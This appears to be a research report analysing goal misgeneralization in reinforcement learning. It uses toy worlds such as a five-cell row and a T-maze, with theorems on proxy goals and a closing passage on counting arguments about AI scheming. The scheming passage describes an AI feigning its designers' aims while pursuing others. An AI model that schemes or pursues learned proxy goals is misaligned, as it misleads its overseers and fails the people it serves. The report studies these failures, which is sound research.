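| Trip 2, alternative | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

After collecting terms, the inequalities require only that w_stops be no greater than any of 3w_cost, w_night − w_cost and w_night + w_cost. Whatever the weights on cost and night travel, a sufficiently negative weight on stops meets all three conditions. Every flight Alice turned down had a stop, so her choices are good evidence that she dislikes stops but poor evidence about everything else.

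The assistant starts to choose badly when the number of stops no longer distinguishes the flights. Suppose Alice must choose between two nonstop flights, one by day at a cost of 3 and one by night at a cost of 9. Under her own weights, the flights score −3 and −12, but under the assistant's weights they score 3 and 11, so it books the night flight. In Shah and colleagues' test, the assistant likewise picks the worst flight on offer. An assistant with a separate table entry for each flight would have no basis for preferring one unseen flight over another.

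Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because the assistant remains capable of serving Alice. They assume that someone could quickly retune it by changing its three weights, which could be set to match Alice's own. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would make it reliably choose the most expensive flight, but no weights would make it reliably choose the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for time of day. Shared parameters therefore also limit which proxies a learner can carry into new situations.

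Three shared weights are therefore enough to cause this kind of failure, even without gradient descent. The example does not show how often such failures occur, since Shah and colleagues built it by hand and chose weights that would fail. The assistant also learns from Alice's choices rather than from rewards for its own actions, so the example illustrates the role of shared parameters more directly than it illustrates reinforcement learning.

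### Networks with a fixed kernel

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that for an agent to generalize to new observations, an update on a training state must change its policy in unseen test states. They call this effect of one state's update on another state "interference". Their condition is very close to this report's claim about goal misgeneralization, but it concerns generalization of any kind, whether or not it serves the intended goal.

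They also derive what happens to states that the updates leave out, assuming that the kernel and the agent's policy stay fixed. Let V be the value of a state, meaning the expected return from it under that policy, and let V₀ be its value before training. For a new state,

V(new) = V₀(new) + κ K⁻¹ [V(trained) − V₀(trained)]

The bracket lists how much training has changed the value of each trained state. The row κ contains the kernel values between the new state and the trained ones. Here K is the matrix of kernel values among the trained states only, and its inverse K⁻¹ prevents double counting when several trained states resemble each other. The 3/5 in the two-weight example is the simplest case, with κ = 3 and K = 5. With many trained states, the new state's value is still its starting value plus the change the kernel carries over from them.

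Lyle and colleagues illustrated this with 50 states in a circle. The agent always moved to the next state and was rewarded only at state 25, and only states 1 to 40 received updates. The learner used a kernel under which nearby states counted as similar, and the researchers varied how near they had to be. With a narrow kernel, the learner fitted the 40 trained states well and predicted zero for the others. It behaved like a table in the untrained states, so the claim requires parameters that actually connect the trained states to the new ones.

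A wide kernel improved predictions for the ten untrained states when the learner trained on complete observed returns. But it made the predictions diverge when γ was 0.99 and the learner built its targets from its own estimates, as Q-learning does. Achiam and colleagues describe how this can happen. A network that generalizes too strongly raises the values of state-action pairs missing from the data. Those values enter the targets for other pairs, which raises the values of the missing pairs further. A learner whose estimates grow without limit is unlikely to pursue any goal well, so strong sharing can also lead to capability failures.

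The kernel of a real network changes during training because the gradients depend on the current weights. In theory, this change disappears as the network's layers become infinitely wide. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extend this theory to conditions closer to deep Q-learning in practice, where the training data arrive in changing batches and the targets are held fixed for a while between updates. They prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network still stays constant, and they derive a formula for the network's value estimate at any input.

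If the network trains on one batch for long enough, that formula becomes

Q(new) = Q_before(new) + κ K⁻¹ [targets − Q_before(batch)]

This has the same form as the result of Lyle and colleagues. An infinitely wide network therefore behaves like a weighted sum of very many features, and the reasoning about two weights applies to it. St-Arnaud and colleagues also note that the choice and order of batches affect the final estimates even when the kernel is constant. Two such networks trained on the same states in different orders could assign different values to a new state.

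Their experiments are a limited test of how far this applies in practice. They used small grid worlds where the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door before reaching the goal. To study learning from changing batches, St-Arnaud and colleagues used their formula in place of a network and found that its training error rose when new data arrived, then quickly fell again. This supports the claim that the formula learns stably, but it doesn't show that networks of ordinary size follow it. The paper does not address proxies or goals.

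### When the kernel changes during training

Lyle and colleagues warn that the fixed-kernel analysis does not account for how a network's features evolve. To study this in real networks, they took a set of states, updated the network once on each in turn, and recorded how much the values of the others changed. In a table, only the updated state's value would change. If a single weight determined every value, every update would change the values of all the states in the same pattern.

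After deep Q-networks were trained on Atari video games with frequent rewards, an update for one state affected other states less than it had before training, so the networks behaved more like a table. In networks that received no reward, updates still carried over strongly between states. One proposed explanation is that Q-learning's early targets vary sharply from one state to the next, and fitting them trains the network to treat neighbouring states separately. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, updates carried over more between states in networks that learned a policy than in separate networks that learned values, at least early in training.

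A value-learning network may remain vulnerable to goal misgeneralization even as it shares less between states, for two reasons. Lyle and colleagues measured sharing between states the agent had already encountered, which may differ from sharing with new ones. Also, a network's values in a new state reflect all of its updates, including early ones made when it still shared strongly. If those updates gave it a preference for going right, later updates that affect only familiar states would leave that preference in place in new ones.

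The amount of sharing also depends on the training procedure, as well as the network's design. Lyle and colleagues trained fresh networks to imitate the finished policies of agents trained on ProcGen. The new networks performed significantly better than the originals on unseen levels of several games, although they learned only from the original agents. These results are scores, so they don't show whether any of the remaining failures involved a proxy.

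Achiam and colleagues measured the kernel in untrained networks with one to four hidden layers, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated walking and running tasks. For each pair, they divided the average size of the off-diagonal entries by the diagonal entry. This ratio tended to rise with depth and showed no clear relation to width. It also depended on the function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero, often had the highest ratios, and networks with a sine function had low ones.

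Andrews and colleagues studied a network halfway through training to control a simulated traffic light, which must balance two queues of cars. They tracked the value of one action in one state over 200 updates. When that pair was in the batch, its value moved by 0.07 or 0.10 on average, depending on the sign of the error. When it was not, individual updates still changed its value, which would never happen in a table, but the average change was only −0.0003, so most of the carry-over in this case was noise that cancelled out. The measurement covers only one pair, which the agent visited often. A new state would have no updates of its own to correct a small but steady drift.

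None of these measurements could identify the goal that a network carries into new states. Achiam and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the kernel entries, which discards their signs. In the five-cell world, the learners with c = 2 and c = 1/2 both carry three fifths of each update into the test states, but the sign of the kernel sends one to the wall and the other to the coin.

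## A second view: merging states is enough, even in a table

A tabular agent can pursue a proxy if its table leaves out part of the state. Suppose the five-cell agent's table has ten entries, one for each combination of the agent's cell and action, and doesn't record where the coin is. Training with the coin in cell 5 brings the entries for cells 1 to 4 to about +1 for right and −1 for left. When the coin moves to cell 1, the agent still uses those entries, so it walks right from cell 3 to cell 5.

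Training episodes end when the agent reaches cell 5, so both table entries for that cell are still zero. With random tie-breaking, the agent pushes against the wall half the time and steps back to cell 4 the other half. From cell 4 it returns immediately. If learning has stopped, it spends two thirds of its time in cell 5 and one third in cell 4, and it never reaches the coin.

The agent also passes the mirror test for a learned proxy, since it goes left after training with the coin in cell 1. Q-learning on a lookup table, with a correct reward, has therefore produced an agent that walks purposefully away from the coin in states it never visited during training. The claim that tabular learners cannot do this is false if taken literally.

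### Ten entries for forty pairs

The reply is that this table is a function approximator, with ten entries for the world's 40 state-action pairs. Each pair's value is a weighted sum of features, with one feature for each combination of cell and action. The kernel is 1 between two pairs that share a cell and an action, and 0 otherwise. An update for going right in (3, 5) therefore changes the value of going right in (3, 1) by the same amount. The two-weight learner that ended up at the wall carried over only three fifths of each update. The kernel also explains why the agent hesitates in cell 5, since no training pair shares that cell and so no update changes its values.

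Goal misgeneralization therefore requires sharing between states, and "tabular" has to mean a table over full states. This makes the claim harder to apply, because a program's code alone doesn't show whether its table qualifies. If the coin never moves, the agent's cell is the full state and the same ten entries are an ordinary table. They become a function approximator only when the coin can be somewhere else, because each entry is then shared between states with different coin positions.

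It is also unclear whether this example is goal misgeneralization. The two-weight learner could have learned to go to the coin, but this table could not, because (3, 5) and (3, 1) require different actions and share their entries. Changing the entries so that the agent reaches a coin in cell 1 would make it miss one in cell 5. It might be fairer to say that the agent can't see the coin than that it has the wrong goal. The example would be more convincing if the learner could see the coin and had learned to ignore it.

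Merging also makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose the agent keeps learning at test with α = 0.1, starting from entries of 0.995 for right and −0.995 for left. In each of cells 2, 3 and 4, it has to go right 57 times before the entry for right falls below the entry for left, so its first test episode takes about 344 steps. The agent with a table over full states had nothing to unlearn and took about 4.6 steps on average.

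### State aggregation

Deliberate merging of this kind is called state aggregation, and its literature classes it as function approximation. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, extend it to "soft" clusters, where a state s belongs to cluster x with probability P(x | s). The learner stores values only for clusters, and the value of an action in a state is a weighted sum:

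Q(s, a) = Σₓ P(x | s) Q(x, a)

In ordinary aggregation each state belongs to exactly one cluster, while in soft aggregation it can belong to several with different probabilities. Even a little sharing is then enough for the agent to learn a proxy. Suppose every state in the five-cell world belongs to a private cluster with probability 0.99 and to a cluster for the agent's cell with probability 0.01. After training, the private cluster of (3, 1) still holds zero for both actions, while the cluster for cell 3 holds +1 for right and −1 for left. The values in (3, 1) are therefore 0.01 for right and −0.01 for left, so an agent that always takes the higher-valued action goes right every time.

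Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning with fixed clusters converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. What it converges to depends on how often the agent visits each state, which is not so for a full table. With γ = 0, the value of an action in a cluster is the average reward over the agent's visits:

Q(x, a) = Σₛ P(s | x) R(s, a)

P(s | x) is the share of visits to cluster x that fall on state s. Suppose training did include the coin in cell 1, on a third of the agent's visits to cell 3. The merged entry for right would settle at 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the agent would still go right. A table over full states would learn the correct action for both coin positions. The merged table would at least fail during training, where a designer could notice.

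Whether merging does any harm depends on what the merged states have in common. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate a classification from their earlier work, which has five types of merging:

| Merged states must agree on | Q-learning with one set of entries per merged group |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to other groups | converges to an optimal policy |
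| Action values under every policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under the optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | may not converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but its highest-valued actions are optimal |
| The best action only | can converge to a policy that is not optimal |

The types run from strict to loose. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a merging that satisfies one condition also satisfies the looser ones. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) adds the qualification that two states can agree on rewards and transitions and still have different values under a policy that uses the variable the merging ignores, because the policy may act differently in the states that follow.

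Merging states that have the same best action can lead a learner to choose a worse action. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example with two variables, X and Y, in which an agent can act optimally without knowing Y. When X = 0, the best action gives less immediate reward but leads to a more valuable state with X = 1. A learner that merges the two states with X = 1 treats both actions as leading to the same state, so it takes the one with the higher immediate reward.

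Across the whole five-cell world, the cell-only table fails even the loosest condition, because it merges (3, 5) and (3, 1), which have different best actions. On the four training states alone, it meets every condition, because no two of them share a cell and so the table merges nothing. All the guarantees therefore hold for the training states, but they don't extend to the test.

### How a learner comes to merge states by itself

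So far, a designer has chosen to leave out the coin. Jong and Stone describe a learner that works out which variables to drop. It learns a task many times with ordinary Q-learning, then tests statistically whether the same action is best whatever value a variable takes. They tried this on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. While the passenger was waiting at one corner, the test showed that the destination was irrelevant in every cell. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the destination mattered in all but four cells.

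The method then uses a trained classifier to extend its findings from visited to unvisited states, which Jong and Stone acknowledge as a source of error. In the five-cell world, the training data contain only one coin position, so they give no evidence that the coin's position matters. A learner that ignored the coin for this reason would reduce its full table to the cell-only one. As a safeguard, Jong and Stone offer each merging as an optional extra action, which the agent can learn to avoid where it works badly, but only after trying it in the new states.

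Singh and colleagues describe another method, which adjusts the cluster probabilities during learning to reduce errors in the value estimates. Each state has its own cluster probabilities, stored separately like the entries of a table, but all states share the cluster values. A state that the agent never visits keeps its initial probabilities. If those are equal, the state's value is the plain average of all the clusters' values. Applied to action values in the five-cell world, this method would make right look best in every test state, because right earned +1 everywhere in training.

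A neural network can merge states without any special procedure. If a variable has no influence on the network's output, the network has merged all the states that differ only in that variable. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain why a network might ignore a variable that matters. They call a representation of the state Markov if the states it merges together have, for every action, the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each merged group. A weaker property, π-Markov, requires this only for the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there.

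Their Proposition 1 states that, for any policy and any Markov representation from which no variable can be removed, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no more variables, and in some cases fewer. The proof uses the fact that a policy that never takes a certain action never reaches the states that only this action leads to. The learner then has fewer states to tell apart, so it may need fewer variables. If the policy always stays in place, the learner needs none.

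The proposition shows that a smaller representation exists, but a learner may not find it. When that representation drops a necessary variable, Suau and colleagues call it confounded by the policy, because the agent's own behavior creates a correlation that makes the variable look redundant.

In the five-cell world, by contrast, the environment creates the correlation because the coin never moves. Suau and colleagues draw the same contrast with the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, who built the correlation into their training levels. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives a recent example of a correlation built into training. A formatting cue appears on factual questions that call for a web search but not on mathematics questions that call for a Python interpreter. When the cue appears on a mathematics question at test time, the agent runs a web search.

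### The Frozen T-Maze

To show that a policy can create its own correlation, Suau and colleagues trained agents in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must travel right to the goal of the same colour. Its reward is +1 at the correct goal, −1 at the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so the network receives a stack of past observations as memory.

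An agent that moves at random needs both the signal and its location to determine which goal will give a reward. A trained agent may need only its location after the first step. If it always goes up after green and down after purple, and the two routes never overlap, its location identifies the signal, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the correct goal, but one that goes by location will head for the goal at the end of the route it is now on.

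They compared two learning methods, with ten runs of each. PPO learns only from the current policy's recent experience. DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, also reuses older experience stored in a replay buffer. With PPO, the return on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to its preferred routes. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, DQN kept doing well in both mazes long after it had settled on an optimal policy. When the buffer held only the latest 10,000, DQN's return on the icy maze fell too.

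More varied experience helped. DQN with the small buffer could generalize if it kept taking random actions 10 percent of the time. PPO no longer deteriorated when random actions replaced 20 percent of the agent's own. This randomness was not enough in Key2Door, another environment, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

A fall in return could have other causes, so Suau and colleagues also checked whether the PPO network was using the signal. They swapped green for purple in its input and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right cell, close to the goals. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps, and by 100,000 the swap had an effect only at the starting position.

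This answers the worry about blindness, since the signal was in the network's input and had once influenced its choices. A third environment, Diversion, shows the same thing without requiring memory. The agent observes its current row and column, and PPO learns to disregard the row because the agent's usual route never leaves the top row.

The maze is less direct evidence for the claim about unvisited states. The ice pushes the agent onto paths that were probable in the original maze, so the agent may well have visited those states early in training. The experiment shows that training on the preferred routes can undo what a network learned about other states, which also requires shared parameters.

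### A table over full histories

Suau and colleagues expect tabular learners to avoid the problem, because every state has its own entry in the table. They add that algorithms that merge states in a table normally do so before learning the policy, although Jong and Stone's method is an exception because it starts from learned policies. They did not run a tabular learner, but the update rule is enough to work out what one would do.

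In the T-Maze a full state is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. A history that begins with green and one that begins with purple are different states even if the agent ends up in the same cell. After a slip on the ice, there are two cases:

- If the agent tried that history often enough during early exploration, its entries still favour the correct goal. Later training on the preferred routes can't alter them.
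- If the agent never experienced that history, it has no learned preference for either goal.

Neither case produces the network's failure, but most histories would be new to the table. With four possible moves, eight steps allow 65,536 action sequences for each signal, and the table learns each one separately. When it failed on the ice, it would usually be because it had not learned what action to take after that history.

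A table keyed by the current observation can tell green from purple at the start, but it then merges all histories that lead to the same cell. It can learn to go up after green, down after purple, and then straight to the nearer goal, which is optimal without ice. On the ice, it would go straight to the wrong goal, even though it uses no neural network.

### Rare experiences and the advantage function

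The network in the T-Maze could have kept the signal, so it matters what made it stop. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, traces part of the answer to how the training update weights each experience. Policy-gradient methods can scale an update by the action's value or by its advantage over the policy's average. If the learner's representation Φ merges several states, that average runs over all of them. Suau shows that the advantage then equals

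A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur within the merged group, and Q̃ is the average value of the group's other state-action pairs. The first bracket shrinks the updates for common experiences relative to those for rare ones.

His worked example uses a version of Key2Door where the agent sees both its location and whether it has the key. The reward for opening the door is +1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step gives a reward of −0.01. Suau supposes that the learner represents only the location, and calculates what happens at location 6, next to the door.

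| | Agent acts at random | Agent picks the best action 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has the key at location 6 | 0.832 | 0.999 |
| Going right with the key: value | 1 | 1 |
| Going right with the key: advantage | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Going right without the key: value | 0 | 0 |
| Going right without the key: advantage | −0.695 | −0.994 |

An update scaled by the raw value pushes the agent toward going right when it has the key and does nothing when it lacks the key, because the value there is zero. If the update is scaled by the advantage instead, the common visits with the key have hardly any effect once the policy is good, while the rare visits without it push the agent strongly away from going right.

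In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of Key2Door, the T-Maze and Diversion, while agents trained on raw values did poorly. The earlier PPO agents had failed even though PPO uses advantages by default. Suau attributes this to most implementations rescaling the advantages within each batch, which cancels the effect. Agents trained with that rescaling also failed. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

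Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments, since these three were designed to expose the problem. The networks shared parameters under either kind of update, but only some stopped using the key or the signal. Sharing makes it possible for a learner to merge states, and the details of training influence whether it does so. If a designer has left the key out of the table, no reweighting can restore it, because the table has a single entry for states the agent needs to tell apart.

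### A planner that learns only the rewards

Merging states can also give a wrong goal to an agent whose skill does not depend on merging. Suppose a programmer gives the agent a correct model of how its actions change the world, and the agent learns only a table of rewards. It plans by choosing the course of action with the highest total reward according to the table. For this agent, let the reward be +1 for arriving at the coin and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9.

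First, let the table record rewards by the cell in which the agent arrives. Training with the coin in cell 5 leaves an entry of 1 for that cell and 0 for the others. When the coin moves to cell 1, the planner still counts on a reward for every arrival in cell 5, including each time it bumps into the wall there and stays. For the best plan from each cell it computes these values:

| Agent's cell, coin in cell 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
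|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best plan | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| First move | right | right | right | right |

From any start, the agent takes the shortest route to where the coin used to be. In a larger maze, it would do so even around walls it had never encountered, as long as the model included them. This is a better example of skilled pursuit than the cell-only Q-table, which only gives a preferred action for each cell. Continued learning doesn't correct the agent's behavior either, because each unrewarded arrival shrinks the entry for cell 5 by a fraction α but leaves it above zero, and no other cell has a positive entry.

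When the table records rewards by full state, the entry for arriving in (5, 5) is 1, but with the coin in cell 1 the agent can never get there, because no action moves the coin. The agent can still plan, but every plan has a value of zero, so with random tie-breaking it wanders, just as the agent with the full table of action values did.

In the cell-keyed version, the sharing is in the reward table, where one entry serves every coin position. The model also covers new states, but training didn't change it. Keying rewards by cell is a plausible design, since learners that build models often merge states when data are scarce, as *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) notes. Walsh and colleagues show the risk of merging in a small grid world with four variables. The loosest of their five types of merging kept only the horizontal position,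 and planning with that variable alone gave poor policies in related worlds. Their method keeps any variable that was relevant in at least one earlier world, but they caution that a small sample of worlds may not reveal all the variables that matter.

Planning can also create sharing without merging states. Suppose a lever in cell 4 sends the coin to cell 5, and the planner again records rewards by full state. With the coin in cell 1 and the agent in cell 3, the coin is two steps to the left, but the table has no reward for reaching it there. The planner therefore goes right, pulls the lever and collects the coin in cell 5, one step later than necessary. It is competently pursuing "reach the coin in cell 5" from a state it never visited, even though every state has its own entry in the table. The entry for (5, 5) governs its behaviour in any state from which the model includes a route there.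 The claim still holds, because it requires only that parameters changed by training govern behaviour in new states. But a separate entry for every state rules out a learned proxy only if the agent reads its actions directly from the entries for its current state.

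## A third view: the training signal permits the proxy, whatever the learner

On the third view, goal misgeneralization comes from the training signal, and how the learner stores its policy is secondary. In the original five-cell training, for example, no reward counts against going right.

Shah and colleagues give the general form of this argument. A learner chooses a function from inputs to outputs. In reinforcement learning, the inputs are states (or histories of observations) and the outputs are actions. Each setting of the learner's parameters gives one available function, and a scoring rule rates each function on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two functions score well in training but behave differently at test.

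A table fits this description. If its 40 entries are the parameters, two tables can agree on the eight entries that training covers and disagree on the other 32. One may send the agent to a coin in cell 1 and the other to the opposite wall, even though both have the same training score. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows only that both outcomes can occur and doesn't predict which one will.

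### Theorem 1

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the argument precise. They divide an environment into levels, each a fixed configuration for an episode. In the five-cell world, each position of the coin is a level. They assume that the agent can observe the level, and their policies assign action probabilities to every combination of level and state.

They then classify levels by what the proxy goal leads to:

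- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

The definitions are deliberately asymmetric between the two goals because they classify levels by whether training there discourages the proxy. Training in a non-distinguishing level never does, while training in a distinguishing level discourages at least some ways of pursuing it.

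Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, where α is smaller than β. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. Since real training rarely finds the exact optimum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy whose average return in training is within a tolerance ε of the best. They scale rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1.

Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

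- Its average return in training is within ε of the best.
- In deployment, it is optimal for the proxy goal.
- In deployment, its return on the intended goal is more than βC below the best.

The proof assembles this policy level by level. For each distinguishing level, take a policy that is optimal for the proxy and more than C short on the intended goal, which exists by definition. For each remaining level, take any policy that is optimal for the proxy. The combined policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. In the others it can lose at most 1, so

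training return ≥ best − α ≥ best − ε

In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so

deployment return < best − βC

If α is 0, the theorem holds even with a tolerance of 0. In the original five-cell training, where the coin never moves, a policy that always goes right is exactly optimal.

The theorem applies to tables at least as well as to networks, because its proof does not depend on shared parameters. The coin's position and the agent's cell together make up the full state, so a table over full states stores a policy that assigns actions to every level and state. The proof also relies on choosing the behaviour in one level without changing it in another. A table always allows this, but a learner with a few shared weights may not be able to represent every combination of behaviours.

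However, this theorem is about which policies exist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias". They treat training as a process that may return any policy within the tolerance, whereas a tabular learner is a much more specific process.

### A coin on the left in one episode out of a hundred

Suppose the coin is in cell 1 in 1% of training episodes and in cell 5 in the rest. An episode scores 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if the agent is at the far end when time runs out. For simplicity, the score ignores how long the agent takes.

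| Policy | Score, coin in cell 5 | Score, coin in cell 1 | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Go right if the coin is in cell 5, otherwise move between cells 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

Always going right lowers the training score by only 0.01, so it is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.02. The last policy in the table is also acceptable, although it has no recognisable goal when the coin is on the left. At this tolerance, the training score permits the proxy only because it permits any behaviour in those episodes, as long as the agent is perfect in the others.

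A tabular learner keeps updating after it finds an acceptable policy. Out of 10,000 episodes, about 100 will have the coin on the left, and each visit moves the entry for the action taken toward its own target. The other episodes don't affect those entries because they update different ones. With the original step-by-step rewards and entries that start at zero, after one episode with the coin on the left, the agent goes straight to the coin whenever it is there.

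Even entries that started at the proxy's values would reverse within a few hundred steps, as those of the cell-only table did. What a table learns about a state therefore depends on the number of visits to it, not on their share of training. If the coin were on the left in only one of every 10,000 episodes on average, a run of 10,000 episodes would have a 37% chance of never including such an episode, in which case the entries would keep their starting values.

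A table can still get stuck if the reward gives less guidance. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the coin and nothing for any other step, all entries start at zero, and ties always go right. When the coin is on the left, the agent walks to the wall and stays there. It never receives a reward, so the entries for those episodes stay at zero and its score stays at 0.99 indefinitely. Making one action in ten random would help very little, since the agent would need about 150,000 steps on average to reach the coin from cell 3.

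This tabular learner settles on a policy that matches the proxy, as the third view would predict, but it again goes right only because of the tie-breaking rule. With random tie-breaking, it would reach the coin in the first such episode and begin to learn from there.

The two-weight learner with c = 2 also stops following the proxy. With the original step-by-step rewards and a step size of 0.1, one episode with the coin on the left changes its trained weights from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, −0.2). Further training with the coin in cell 5 moves them to (0.68, 0.16). With these weights, going right has a value of −0.36 when the coin is on the left, so the agent goes left from then on.

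So the tolerance in Theorem 1 describes neither of these small learners well. It is more realistic for large networks, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments showed that networks can keep pursuing a proxy when a small share of their training levels count against it.

### Training against the worst level

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's return. For each policy, an adversary picks the distribution of levels that makes average regret as large as possible, and the objective is to choose the policy for which this worst-case average is smallest.

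By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever mix of the specified levels deployment contains. A policy that can tell levels apart can be optimal in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. An acceptable policy therefore has regret of at most ε under any distribution over these levels.

In the five-cell world, always going right has a regret of 0 when the coin is in cell 5 and a regret of 1 when it is in cell 1. An adversary would put the coin in cell 1 every time, so the policy would no longer be acceptable at a tolerance of 0.02. Training would also visit the states whose entries a tabular learner would otherwise have left blank.

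The guarantee depends on training the agent in the distinguishing levels and rewarding it correctly there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that other assumptions may be necessary if no such level is available before deployment. The third view is strongest in that case, because no amount of optimization can then rule out the proxy.

### Counting the ways to fill the blanks

Suppose again that the coin is never on the left in training. A deterministic policy chooses left or right in each of the 20 states where the agent must act. Training settles four of these choices, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies that perform perfectly in training. One goes to the coin from every state, one goes right in every state, and the other 65,534 differ from each of these in at least one state.

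The test starts in cell 3 with the coin in cell 1, so only these differences in cells 2 to 5 can affect the result. Counting the possible combinations of choices in those cells gives the same odds as for a table with random starting values: 1/4 for reaching the coin, 1/8 for ending up against the far wall and 5/8 for moving back and forth.

Both kinds of competent behaviour become rarer as the row gets longer. In a row of n cells, with n odd and the agent starting in the middle, reaching the coin requires the correct choice in (n − 1)/2 cells. Ending at the far wall requires one more correct choice, because the agent must also keep pushing right once it gets there.

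| Cells in the row | Reaches the coin | Ends at the far wall | Moves back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 29/32 |
| 21 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,048 | 2,045/2,048 |

Even in a world as simple as the 21-cell row, fewer than one in 2,000 ways of filling the blanks would look like pursuit of the proxy. Theorem 1 guarantees that such a table exists, but a learner that fills the blanks at random would almost never produce one and would almost always produce a capability failure instead.

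The count gives probabilities only because random starting values make each filling equally likely and training doesn't change the blanks. A different starting rule would give different probabilities. For example, if the agent always breaks ties by going right, every table sends it to the wall, however long the row is.

The same difference between tables and networks appears in a precaution that Shah and colleagues suggest, in which a system would represent all the functions that fit the training data and defer to a human where they disagree. They warn that this may be too cautious if it requires unanimity. With the 65,536 policies above, the system would have to ask for help in every untrained state, because half of the policies go left there and half go right.

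### The dispute over counting arguments

If networks filled in what training leaves open as randomly as this, they too would usually fail without any recognisable goal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a similar argument from counting about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its designers' aims while pursuing others. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour.

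Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, a network trained on only 992 addition problems. The number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and the share of them that get even half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. The network still generalized to new problems, though counting functions would lead us to expect it to fail. Wider networks also usually generalize better, though they can represent more functions and so should do worse by the same reasoning.

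Belrose and Pope reject one possible explanation, that networks cannot represent the bad functions. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training set and badly on other data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on a test set. Many had weights close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on the test set.

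This is also a good reason not to infer from Theorem 1 that a learner will adopt the proxy, but it doesn't show that a network will adopt the intended goal. The network in the arithmetic example learned a pattern that carried over to new problems of the same kind. "Go right" also carries over, and it fits the training data perfectly in the five-cell world.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point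 along a radius and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint.

A paradox also arises in the five-cell example, where the proxy's share depends on what we count. Counting table entries gives it a share of 1/8. We can instead count the two-weight learners that fit the training rewards with both weights at zero or above. Their first weight, w₁, can be anything from 0 to 1, and they assign going right a value of 1 − 2w₁ when the coin is in cell 1. Half of this range therefore sends the agent right and half sends it left. The features ignore the agent's cell, so its preference is the same in every cell and it doesn't wander, except possibly at w₁ = ½, where the two actions tie.

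Sharing parameters therefore removes nearly all the incoherent policies from the count but leaves the proxy and the intended goal, which is why the type of learner matters even when the training signal is identical. However, the count over weights is no better for predicting the outcome. Gradient descent from zero with c = 2 always reaches w₁ = 0.2, so the proxy's probability is 1, and with c = ½ that probability is 0.

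Readers who discussed Belrose and Pope's essay defended a more careful version of the counting argument. They pointed out that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and that simpler functions tend to have more such settings. A count that gives simpler functions more influence no longer predicts failure on new addition problems. It could still predict that a network will learn the wrong goal, if that goal is simpler than the intended goal or if unwanted goals together outweigh the intended one.

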